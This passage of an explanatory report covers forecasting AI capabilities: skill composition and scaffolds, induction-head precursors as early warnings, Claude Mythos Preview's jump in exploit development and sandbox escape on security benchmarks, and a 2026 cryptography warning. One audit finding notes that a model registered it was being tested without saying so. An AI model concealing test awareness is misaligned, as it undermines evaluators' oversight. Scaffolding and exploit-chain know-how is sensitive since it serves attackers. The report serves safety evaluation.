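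Ordinary prompts can produce a similar failure. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with some examples of the two combined. More examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combination. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent on average as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often treated a combined question as one of the simple tasks and did only that task. More examples of the combination helped, as did a format that showed which step of the combination each simple example illustrated.

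Commercial models do better on easier combinations. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested three models on pairs drawn from 22 instructions about an answer's format, length and content, such as using exactly five bullet points. Of the 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy. On about 12 per cent of the rest, the models did significantly worse than their success rates on the two separate instructions predicted, so for most pairs, skill in the parts predicted skill in the whole reasonably well. But the share of instructions that the models followed fell from about 96 per cent with a single instruction to between 20 and 60 per cent with twenty at once.

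### Training on whole tasks

Models learn to combine skills more reliably when training rewards the combination. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one version of a model on single operations, such as inserting an item into a list, and another on sequences of them, rewarding both only for correct final answers. Training on sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, while training on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences. The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to merge. On these tasks, the version trained on single operations stayed near perfect at the individual operations, but its accuracy on the full problems soon fell to almost zero as they grew longer.

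The subject also seems to matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 per cent but did little or nothing for accuracy on problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the opposite for programming. After training, a model that had almost never solved certain unseen combinations solved 60 to 70 per cent of them. The paper suggests that this is because a programmer can often combine two pieces of code by joining them, whereas the mathematical problems required a new line of reasoning. Accuracy stayed near zero on programming tasks that needed a truly different approach.

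Training on small combinations can also help with larger ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training a 4-billion-parameter model on joined pairs of problems raised its accuracy on joined triples from 40 to 69 per cent. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a game where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. The models learned to use arrangements of steps they had not seen, and they mastered shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones.

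This pattern is worrying for safety. Developers want models that can complete whole programming jobs, so they have good reason to train them on combinations of skills, and programming skills seem to combine easily. Attacks that chain several software flaws together are modular in the same way.

### What splitting a task can release

A scaffold is a program that runs a model repeatedly, giving it one step at a time and passing each result to the next step. The two-call test used a very simple scaffold. An evaluator who tested those models only in one call would have reported that they could hardly ever combine the skills, but a user could then have made them succeed almost every time with a few lines of code, without changing the models' parameters.

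Ellis-Mohr and colleagues offer a theory of why extra steps help. In it, a task that needs *m* uses of a skill can't succeed in fewer than *m* steps, however good the model is at each step. Extra steps remove that limit and let the model break a hard step into several easier ones. An ability that seems to require a larger model may therefore appear in a smaller one that is allowed enough steps.

Skill in the parts predicts what a model can do inside a scaffold much better than it predicts what the model can do in one go. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do should split the task, check each step separately and then run the whole sequence. If the model succeeds at each step, its failure at the whole task without the scaffold is weak evidence of safety.

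But someone has to know how to split the task, and in the two-call test the researchers supplied both the skills and their order. *SkillNet* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse when they had to work from a large library of skills than when they were given the official skills directly, especially on hard tasks. A simple scaffold therefore helps experts, who already know the steps, more than it helps beginners.

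### Choosing among half a million pairs

A thousand skills make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. At a dollar per combination, testing every pair would cost about half a million dollars, which a large developer could afford, but testing every set of three would cost about $166 million. The order of the skills can also matter. In a replication reported in *When Skills Fail to Compose*, digit skills scored about 13 per cent in one order and between 44 and 90 per cent in the other. Testing every order would double the number of tests for pairs and multiply the number for sets of three by six. The developer would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, since a replacement skill that works equally well alone may combine quite differently with others.

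Random sampling gives some protection. If an evaluator tests 300 random pairs and finds no dangerous surprise, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs would produce one, but nearly 5,000 pairs could still be dangerous.

Starting from the harm and working backwards is more efficient. If experts list the 20 outcomes they most want to prevent, and each takes five skills, there are at most 200 pairs of skills to test (ten per outcome), along with the 20 complete tasks. The evaluator can then rank the outcomes by how much damage they would do and how close the model is to each. An outcome for which the model has four of the five skills deserves attention before one for which it has two, because in Okawa and colleagues' experiment the combined ability appeared only after the model had learned the slowest part. Outcomes should also rank higher if one step's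 output is easy to feed into the next, or if developers already train on similar sequences. Skills that several outcomes require are worth measuring in every new model.

The weakness of this method is that its list would include only the harmful outcomes the experts thought of. An evaluator should therefore keep some of the budget for testing random combinations, both with a scaffold and in a single call, and add any unexpected success to the list.

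## Forecasting an ability from the circuit that comes before it

Behavioral tests cannot detect an ability that a model does not have yet. But some abilities depend on a known *circuit*, a small group of components in the network that together perform one operation. If one component forms well before the rest, researchers can measure it while the model still fails tests of the ability. A *precursor* is a measurable internal change that comes before an ability and is necessary for it. *Lead time* is the time between a warning signal and the event it predicts. The best-studied precursor is the one for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

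### Two heads that continue a pattern

Suppose a story introduces a Captain Zorb, and a few lines later the word "Captain" comes up again. A model capable of induction will predict "Zorb" next, even if the name never appeared in its training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first, a previous-token head, adds the identity of the preceding token to the model's internal record of each token, so the record for "Zorb" includes the fact that "Captain" came just before it. When the model reaches the second "Captain", the other head, called the induction head, finds that record and raises the probability of "Zorb". Without the information added by the first head, the induction head could only match the second "Captain" with the first, which would not help predict the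 next token.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed roughly constant. That period is perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump, which a single ability rarely produces.

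The new ability also caused new errors. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

One-layer models never gained the ability, which makes sense if the second head has to use what the first recorded. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the network's design so that every head could use the preceding token directly, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned it sooner. In the simplest small models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all of this ability. The evidence for large models is weaker and shows mainly that the heads and the ability appeared at about the same time, in some cases based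 on only 15 copies of the model saved during training.

Kendiukhov (2025) notes in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that previous-token heads form before induction heads, and argues that developers should look for such precursors during training, while they can still intervene. The formation of previous-token heads is a case of potentiation, but researchers don't need replays to find it because they already know the mechanism and can say beforehand which change to watch for.

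### Thirty runs that differed only in seed

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this order of events to make forecasts and scored them. Howe first checked the order in public models. In the Pythia models, a copy saved after about 1 billion tokens had a well-formed previous-token head but almost no induction. The next copy examined, at 2.1 billion, had both the induction head and the ability. Two generations of OLMo, another public family, showed the same order. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined gained the ability at the same point, probably because they shared the main training settings, so Howe could not use them to test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

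Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random seed. They learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and stretches of text often repeated. The repeats came at varying distances, so a model could not succeed by copying from a fixed number of tokens back. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a set score. Howe counted the ability as present once repetition lowered the model's loss by at least 2 in two measurements in a row. A drop of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

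The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15 per cent of the run. The rank correlation between the times of the alarms and the times the ability appeared was 0.977, where 1 would mean the models gained the ability in exactly the order their alarms went off.

Howe also set an alarm on the training loss, choosing its threshold with hindsight to give it the best possible chance. It ranked the runs as well as the precursor alarm did, again at 0.977, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after the ability had arrived. A signal can rank runs almost perfectly just by detecting the ability as it arrives. The two alarms differed only in lead time, but Howe had planned to compare them on ranking alone.

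Induction is also unusually easy to see in the loss, because repetition was so common in Howe's language that learning to use it noticeably lowered the average error. For a rarer ability, the loss would probably give no usable signal, while a precursor might still be measurable. The models' behavior did not help predict when the jump would come either. Their copying improved slightly beforehand, but that improvement had almost no correlation with the jump's timing (−0.03).

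Howe used split conformal prediction to put a margin on each forecast. For half of the runs, Howe forecast the alarm time plus 975 steps and recorded the error. Howe then set the margin for new runs just wide enough to cover 90 per cent of those errors, with a small correction for the limited number of runs. This gave a window about 300 steps wide, and all 15 of the remaining runs fell inside it. The method doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution, but it does require new runs to resemble those used to set the margin. With only 15 test runs, the result is also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82 per cent.

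Someone who had trained these models before would expect the ability to appear between steps 5,650 and 7,400, without looking inside them. Using the precursor circuit narrowed that window from 1,750 steps to 300.

### Blocked runs, blind tests and a timing rule

To test for false alarms, Howe set up 15 runs in which induction could not form. Ten used the same language without any repetition, so nothing rewarded induction, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe had predicted that the first head would form in the ten runs anyway and cause false alarms. The head did not form, because in that language the current token already contains everything a model can use to predict the next.

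Howe then settled on the forecasting rule, recorded it publicly and trained new models with different settings. The last row of the table below comes from a later test of a revised rule.

| Test | Ability arrived in the forecast window | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, runs not used to set the margin | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
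| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, revised rule | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe revised the rule after finding that the gap was not always 975 steps. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Halving the amount of text used for each update made it 2.35 times as long. The first two blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened to have little effect on the pace of learning.

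But the gap grew in proportion to the whole journey. Across 80 runs, including the slower ones, the median alarm came 84.3 per cent of the way to the ability, and every alarm came between 74 and 90 per cent of the way. The ability's arrival time is therefore roughly

t(ability) ≈ 1.19 × t(precursor)

If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the rule predicts the ability at about step 5,950. Howe set the window at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 in this example. In the five runs of the final blind test, the ability appeared at between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm time.

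The revised rule covers more situations but is much less precise. For one of the original models with an alarm at step 5,500, the window would run from about step 6,100 to 7,500, about four fifths of the spread among the 30 runs. The rule is therefore most useful to someone who has changed the training settings and has no earlier runs to go by.

No one knows why the ratio should be near 1.19. Howe hypothesizes that different things a model could learn compete for the same updates, which would delay the precursor and the ability by the same factor.

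### When the first head has another use

In the original language, the first head had only one use, so it formed only where induction was possible. Howe then tried to make the alarm fail by using a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. In this language, a head that carries the preceding token forward improves predictions directly, whether or not anything repeats. Howe trained ten models on it with induction blocked. The alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, but none of them developed the ability.

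A warning is more informative the more often it goes off when the ability is coming than when it isn't. In the first language, the warning went off in all 30 runs that gained the ability and in none of the 15 that could not. In the second language, the head formed in both kinds of run, so its presence did not change the odds of induction, even though induction still required the head.

Feathers are also an unreliable sign of flight if they first evolved for warmth. The problem is probably common in language models, because a part with many uses lowers the loss on many kinds of text, so training tends to produce it early. For example, an alarm triggered by the parts that breaking into software shares with ordinary programming would go off for every capable model.

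Before running the test, Howe had specified a fix, a two-part alarm that goes off only if the first head has formed and the model shows a slight improvement at copying in the same measurement. The slight improvement alone caused brief false alarms in 2 of the 10 runs that later gained the ability. The two signals together caused no false alarms in the new language and ranked those ten runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

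The two-part alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs that Howe built. The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 9 per cent, which would matter to a developer watching for a hundred abilities at once. Part of the warning now comes from behavior, so the alarm would fail for an ability that shows no trace in behavior until its last part is in place.

Another approach is to look at what a part feeds into. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features (patterns of internal activity) that both respond to the colour green. When researchers suppressed one and asked the model for the colour of grass, it answered "red". Suppressing the other didn't affect the grass question, but it changed the model's answer when they asked for the numerical code for green. This second feature fed into later components that handle colour codes. In ten groups of similar-looking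 features, information about such connections helped an AI model guess which feature would change an answer. Its average error in ranking them fell from 0.46 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so similar-looking features remain hard to tell apart.

Howe tried a similar alarm on the first slight rise in the induction head itself. This avoided false alarms in the new language but gave only 550 steps of notice. That head is specific to induction, which prevents the false alarms but also makes it late to form, since it depends on the more general part.

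Howe had already seen several promising alarms fail in 466 runs involving grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. One alarm combined several signals and gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice with few false alarms. Its warning time fell sharply when Howe changed the training method, because the change disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms. Another alarm seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but new runs showed that it had mostly detected whether Howe had intervened in the training. On arithmetic tasks, no alarm could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than the successful runs did before they succeeded.

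Anyone who studied only the successful runs would have missed most of these failures. The blocked runs are Howe's most useful contribution, because researchers could do similar runs for other abilities even if the timing rule's ratio of 1.19 applies only to induction.

### What a developer of large models would need

Howe's method starts from a named ability whose mechanism researchers already understand, and Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Finding one would take research into how models work internally, which has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. A complete account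 of a model's mechanisms had been hard to achieve, while translating internal activity into text was going better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Lindsey gives another reason for the change, which is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers increasingly need to look inside a model to learn what it is doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. One copy of a model turns a list of internal values into a written description, a second copy tries to reconstruct the values from the description, and training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions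 helped reveal cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it.

A tool like this can help catch a model using an ability it already has. Forecasting an ability also requires knowing which unfinished parts will matter later and what they still lack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from the work most likely to supply that knowledge.

Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. From preliminary audits of a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. A project that Cammarata started in 2023 had interpreted about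 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could list a large model's parts much sooner than most of them expected. But such a list would not have prevented Howe's false alarms. The previous-token head has one very clear job, but in the second language that job was useful for two things, only one of which was induction. A list of parts also would not show how they might combine.

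Even with a known precursor, a developer would need comparison runs. Howe points out that companies train their largest models once, with no blocked versions to compare. Howe thinks developers could build such versions at any scale by removing the training data that an ability needs, and that they should include some in which the precursor has another use. Removing repetition from an artificial language is simple, but removing the data that teaches a model to break into software would be much harder, because ordinary programming data may teach most of that skill.

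The timing rule would also need new measurements, since it comes from one ability in two-layer models. If the ratio held in a large training run, a precursor that formed on day 42 would predict an ability on day 50. Eight days is long enough to save copies of the model more often, test them and decide whether to continue. But the lead is a fixed share of the time elapsed, so developers would have less than eight hours' notice of an ability that appeared on day 2.

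A missing precursor could be more informative than one that has formed. Models can form the precursor head for other uses, which causes false alarms, but this doesn't weaken the inference that a model without the head is not about to gain induction. The ability did not come before the head in any of the three public model families that Howe checked. A developer could use the head's absence to decide which tests to postpone, provided that the ability can develop in only one way. It could develop in another way in Olsson and colleagues' altered models, because their design supplied the preceding token directly. Such a model could learn induction without forming the head that Howe's alarm measures.

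## The jump in exploit development with Claude Mythos Preview

The ability to break into software has no known internal precursor, so developers have to judge it by testing what a model does. In early 2026 the test results changed quickly. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to make it generally available, largely because of the model's skill at attacking software. Instead, it gave access to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

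Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. A month earlier, the company had described Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

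Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attributed the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. If they are right, the ability is an exaptation that rose abruptly while Anthropic was optimising something else, as Christiano's remark about by-products suggests. But the claim rests on the company's word. Any large body of training text contains a lot about security, and "explicitly" does not rule out training on programming tasks that overlap with it.

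### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an outsider could misuse. An exploit is a working method of misusing it, for example to run the attacker's own code on someone else's computer. Many flaws only crash the program. To turn a crash into control, an attacker has to gain partial access in a series of steps and get past defences meant to stop each one. Many copies of a model can divide up the search for flaws, but an exploit usually depends on a sequence of steps that must all work.

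The largest reported gains were in exploit development. In one experiment, models had to turn crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser into exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the test as consisting of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, with the browser's outer defences removed.

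Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes against Firefox relied on the same two bugs, which it picked out as the most useful wherever it started. It still beat earlier models when the testers removed both bugs. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

### Harder tests

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two public tests that appeared in the weeks after the announcement. One of them, ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It divides exploit development into 16 sub-capabilities across five ascending tiers, and a program checks each one. The top tier is full code execution, which in a browser is like taking over an entire tab. Mythos Preview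 reached it on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions, although one entry on the public scoreboard did so twice with a private scaffold.

ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in a wider range of software. With a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws permit code execution at all, which would put the models' success rates on those flaws at roughly 27 and 3 per cent. Including successes that used a flaw other than the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36.

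Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, so the results from the UK government's AI Security Institute are a useful check. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
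|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox: write an exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| ExploitGym: write an exploit | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench: full code execution | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Network simulation: finish all 32 steps | 0 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Network simulation: average steps completed | 16 | 22 |

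The last two rows describe the same attempts. Finishing the chain may need only a small improvement at each step, even though it looks like a new ability. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that the first failure ends the attempt. An average of 16 steps then implies a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step and a 21 per cent chance of finishing, while an average of 22 steps implies 97.6 per cent and 46 per cent. With only ten attempts each, the actual results of none and three finishing are compatible with those odds. Real steps are not equally hard, but the calculation suggests that halving the failure rate per step could explain the difference.

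The simulation also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. But the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a determined attacker might achieve more with it.

### How a combined index works

Scores on separate tests are hard to compare with one another or over time. A combined capability index puts models and tests on a single scale, using a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common form, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a test with difficulty *D* is

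score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where *k* sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best reproduce all the known scores. Models need not all have taken the same tests, provided that the tests overlap enough.

If *C* has been rising steadily with time, a straight line through the earlier models gives the date when a new model's score would have been expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds such an index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit writing, and compares new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval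 of 1 to 5. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is more than an incremental gain, but the two intervals overlap, and the seven-month figure is only a rough estimate.

Anthropic made a similar index of general ability from hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and about 300 models. Before Mythos Preview, the trend on this index rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different tests and sets of models. Still, the lead in cybersecurity was not clearly larger than the lead in general ability, which is what one would expect if the cyber abilities followed from general gains.

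Anthropic also compared the speed of progress before and after a chosen model. Progress after Opus 4.5 was 1.86 times as fast as before it, and progress after Opus 4.6 was 4.3 times as fast. The 4.3 figure depends on two models that came out two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview three months later with the same score, the figure would have been about 1.7.

### How easy tests hid the change

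The formula for the index also explains why many people saw no jump at first. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and *k* at 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160, 170 and 180 would score about 12, 50, 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent. The gain in capability is the same each time, but the last one raises the score by less than 2 percentage points. Such a test is saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the models at the top.

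By April 2026 most cybersecurity tests were in that state. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, in each of ten tries. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw but not whether it can exploit it, the rise from 67 to 83 per cent looks like ordinary progress. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym was also close to its real ceiling, because some of its tasks are unclear. Sceptics correctly pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests.

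Saturation also makes an index less reliable, because the index depends on its underlying tests. Anthropic found that most of its tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a wide margin of error around the model's score.

Very hard tests can mislead in the other direction. Every earlier model scored zero on the top tier of ExploitBench, so that tier cannot show how close those models were to succeeding. If scores have levelled off on the easy tests and are still zero on the hard ones, a steady improvement between them will look like a leap. Epoch AI notes that much of the lead in its index comes from a few tests with big jumps, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The lead is probably real, since it appears across many kinds of software, but its size depends on which tests were available.

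### Evidence that progress was continuous

According to leaked material, Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. Anthropic credited the gains to advances by its human researchers, made without much help from AI, and kept the details secret. Size and research advances could both have contributed, and either could put a model above a trend drawn against time even if ability still grew with resources in the usual way. For example, a company that waits longer than usual to build a larger model will produce a jump when it does.

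The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, supports this reading. Anthropic announced it nine days later, and its general ability was only about one point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead. Mythos Preview therefore did not mark the start of a faster trend for the whole Claude family, at least not immediately.

An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which some outside testers had used, was a stage in between. Epoch AI puts its cyber abilities very close to those of GPT-5.5. The version that went to Anthropic's partners in April was much stronger. The Institute's first results probably came from the early checkpoint too, because they include a failure on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which the April version later finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who tested several checkpoints would have seen the ability grow in at least two stages, instead of the one visible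 from comparing only released models.

The case for a jump in finding flaws is weaker still. Earlier models were already good at it. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox's developers were genuine. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to sophisticated cyber capabilities in models throughout 2025 and calls Opus 4.6 itself a notable jump. The security company AISLE says that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognizing a flaw may be easier once someone else has found it.

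The hardest test was probably curl, a data transfer program whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Across 21 large organizations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found a great many flaws with more searching. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in finding flaws is uncertain and may lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that can write exploits can use them to check whether a flaw is real, so the jump in exploit development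 probably also improved the model's ability to find flaws.

### Whether the lower rungs predicted the top

The lowest step on ExploitBench's ladder to full control would have given an observer no warning, because every model could already trigger the flaws. The next steps were more informative. Chrome keeps web pages' code in a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain an attack. Opus 4.6 was the first model that could build footholds inside it. Only Mythos Preview reliably got out, doing so on more than half of the flaws, and in most of those cases it went on to full control.

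One barrier therefore held back nearly all the steps above it, much as colour held back the small blue triangles in Okawa and colleagues' pictures. In February an observer with this ladder could have identified the missing step, but could not have told from the scores when a model would manage it or that the remaining steps would follow almost immediately.

Anthropic's internal tests show a similar jump. The company regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is complete control. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes in the bottom two grades, one in the third and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the bottom two, a handful in the third and fourth, and ten in the fifth. Nobody could have predicted the ten grade-5 crashes from the bottom grades, which only slightly more than doubled.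 The middle grades could give little warning either, because few results fell there.

Earlier models had weak versions of the ability, though. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice on Firefox, which a shorter test would probably have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better on Firefox after the testers removed the two most useful bugs. Anthropic's researchers suspect that it had been choosing the right bugs but failing to turn them into exploits. If so, it already had part of the ability. The scoreboard entry that reached full control twice with a private scaffold also suggests that some of the zeros on ExploitBench reflect how testers ran the models.

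Reliability at the lower steps may have been a better guide than the highest step reached. In June, Anthropic published a test in which models made 50 attempts to trigger each of 18 recently patched flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. Both models could trigger flaws, so a yes-or-no measure of that ability would have missed the difference. Such a difference would have a large effect over a long chain of steps.

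Even someone who read these signs perfectly would have had little time. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anyone outside the company had 19 days of lead time, which matters for how often developers should test. ExploitBench did not exist yet. Its makers could build the ladder because human experts already knew the steps of writing an exploit, but no such list is available for many other dangerous abilities.

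### Later models

Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, improved much less. Anthropic released it in June 2026 as one of two configurations of a new model, and described its cyber abilities as only modestly above those of Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out whole attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2 per cent and Opus 4.8 16.6 per cent. Opus 4.8 was also no more consistent than Opus 4.6 on the 18 patched flaws, measured by how many flaws each model triggered every time. Two generations of Opus had not caught up with Mythos Preview, which fits the view that the jump came from something specific to the larger model.

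Scores on SCONE-bench, which adds up how much simulated money a model can steal through flaws in programs that control cryptocurrency, showed little break from earlier progress. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next best model. But the total had already been doubling every few weeks across Anthropic's models, and Cheng and colleagues treat the result as part of that trend. In May, they expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has since opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, with models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

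### The cryptography warning of December 2026

By the end of the year, the concern had spread from programming mistakes to the mathematics behind encryption. Encryption relies on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. A programmer can repair a flawed program, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, and the only lasting remedy is to replace the method.

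On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with the government's cybersecurity agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They said that American companies working on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but noted that the newest AI models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and that this had real implications for cryptography. They named no method and did not describe how the companies had made the discoveries.

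*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in a separate notice on the same day, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. On 3 December, NIST, the US standards agency, said it had assessed research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026).

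*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that Anthropic had published work on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and that outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to anything in use. NIST's reassurance appears to have been a response to that work. The warning was based on different discoveries, which the companies had disclosed privately.

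Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the warning referred to their findings. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, credits the discoveries to the models themselves. AI clearly took part, but the companies have not disclosed how much the researchers contributed or what methods the models used.

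Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are at risk. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a non-quantum attack on widely used elliptic-curve methods. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such method was broken in the technical sense, which may mean merely that an attack is faster than it should be. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed either account.

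As with Mythos Preview, general skill, here in mathematics, seems to have produced an ability to attack. The parallel is only partial, because the companies have not said whether they trained or prompted the models for codebreaking. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others will too, although the two use similar methods. The companies will not publish exact timelines of the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge how sudden the advance was.

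Luckily for defenders, cryptographers had already developed replacements because they feared quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these replacements because they rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to finish their own switch to the new methods several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

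## Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

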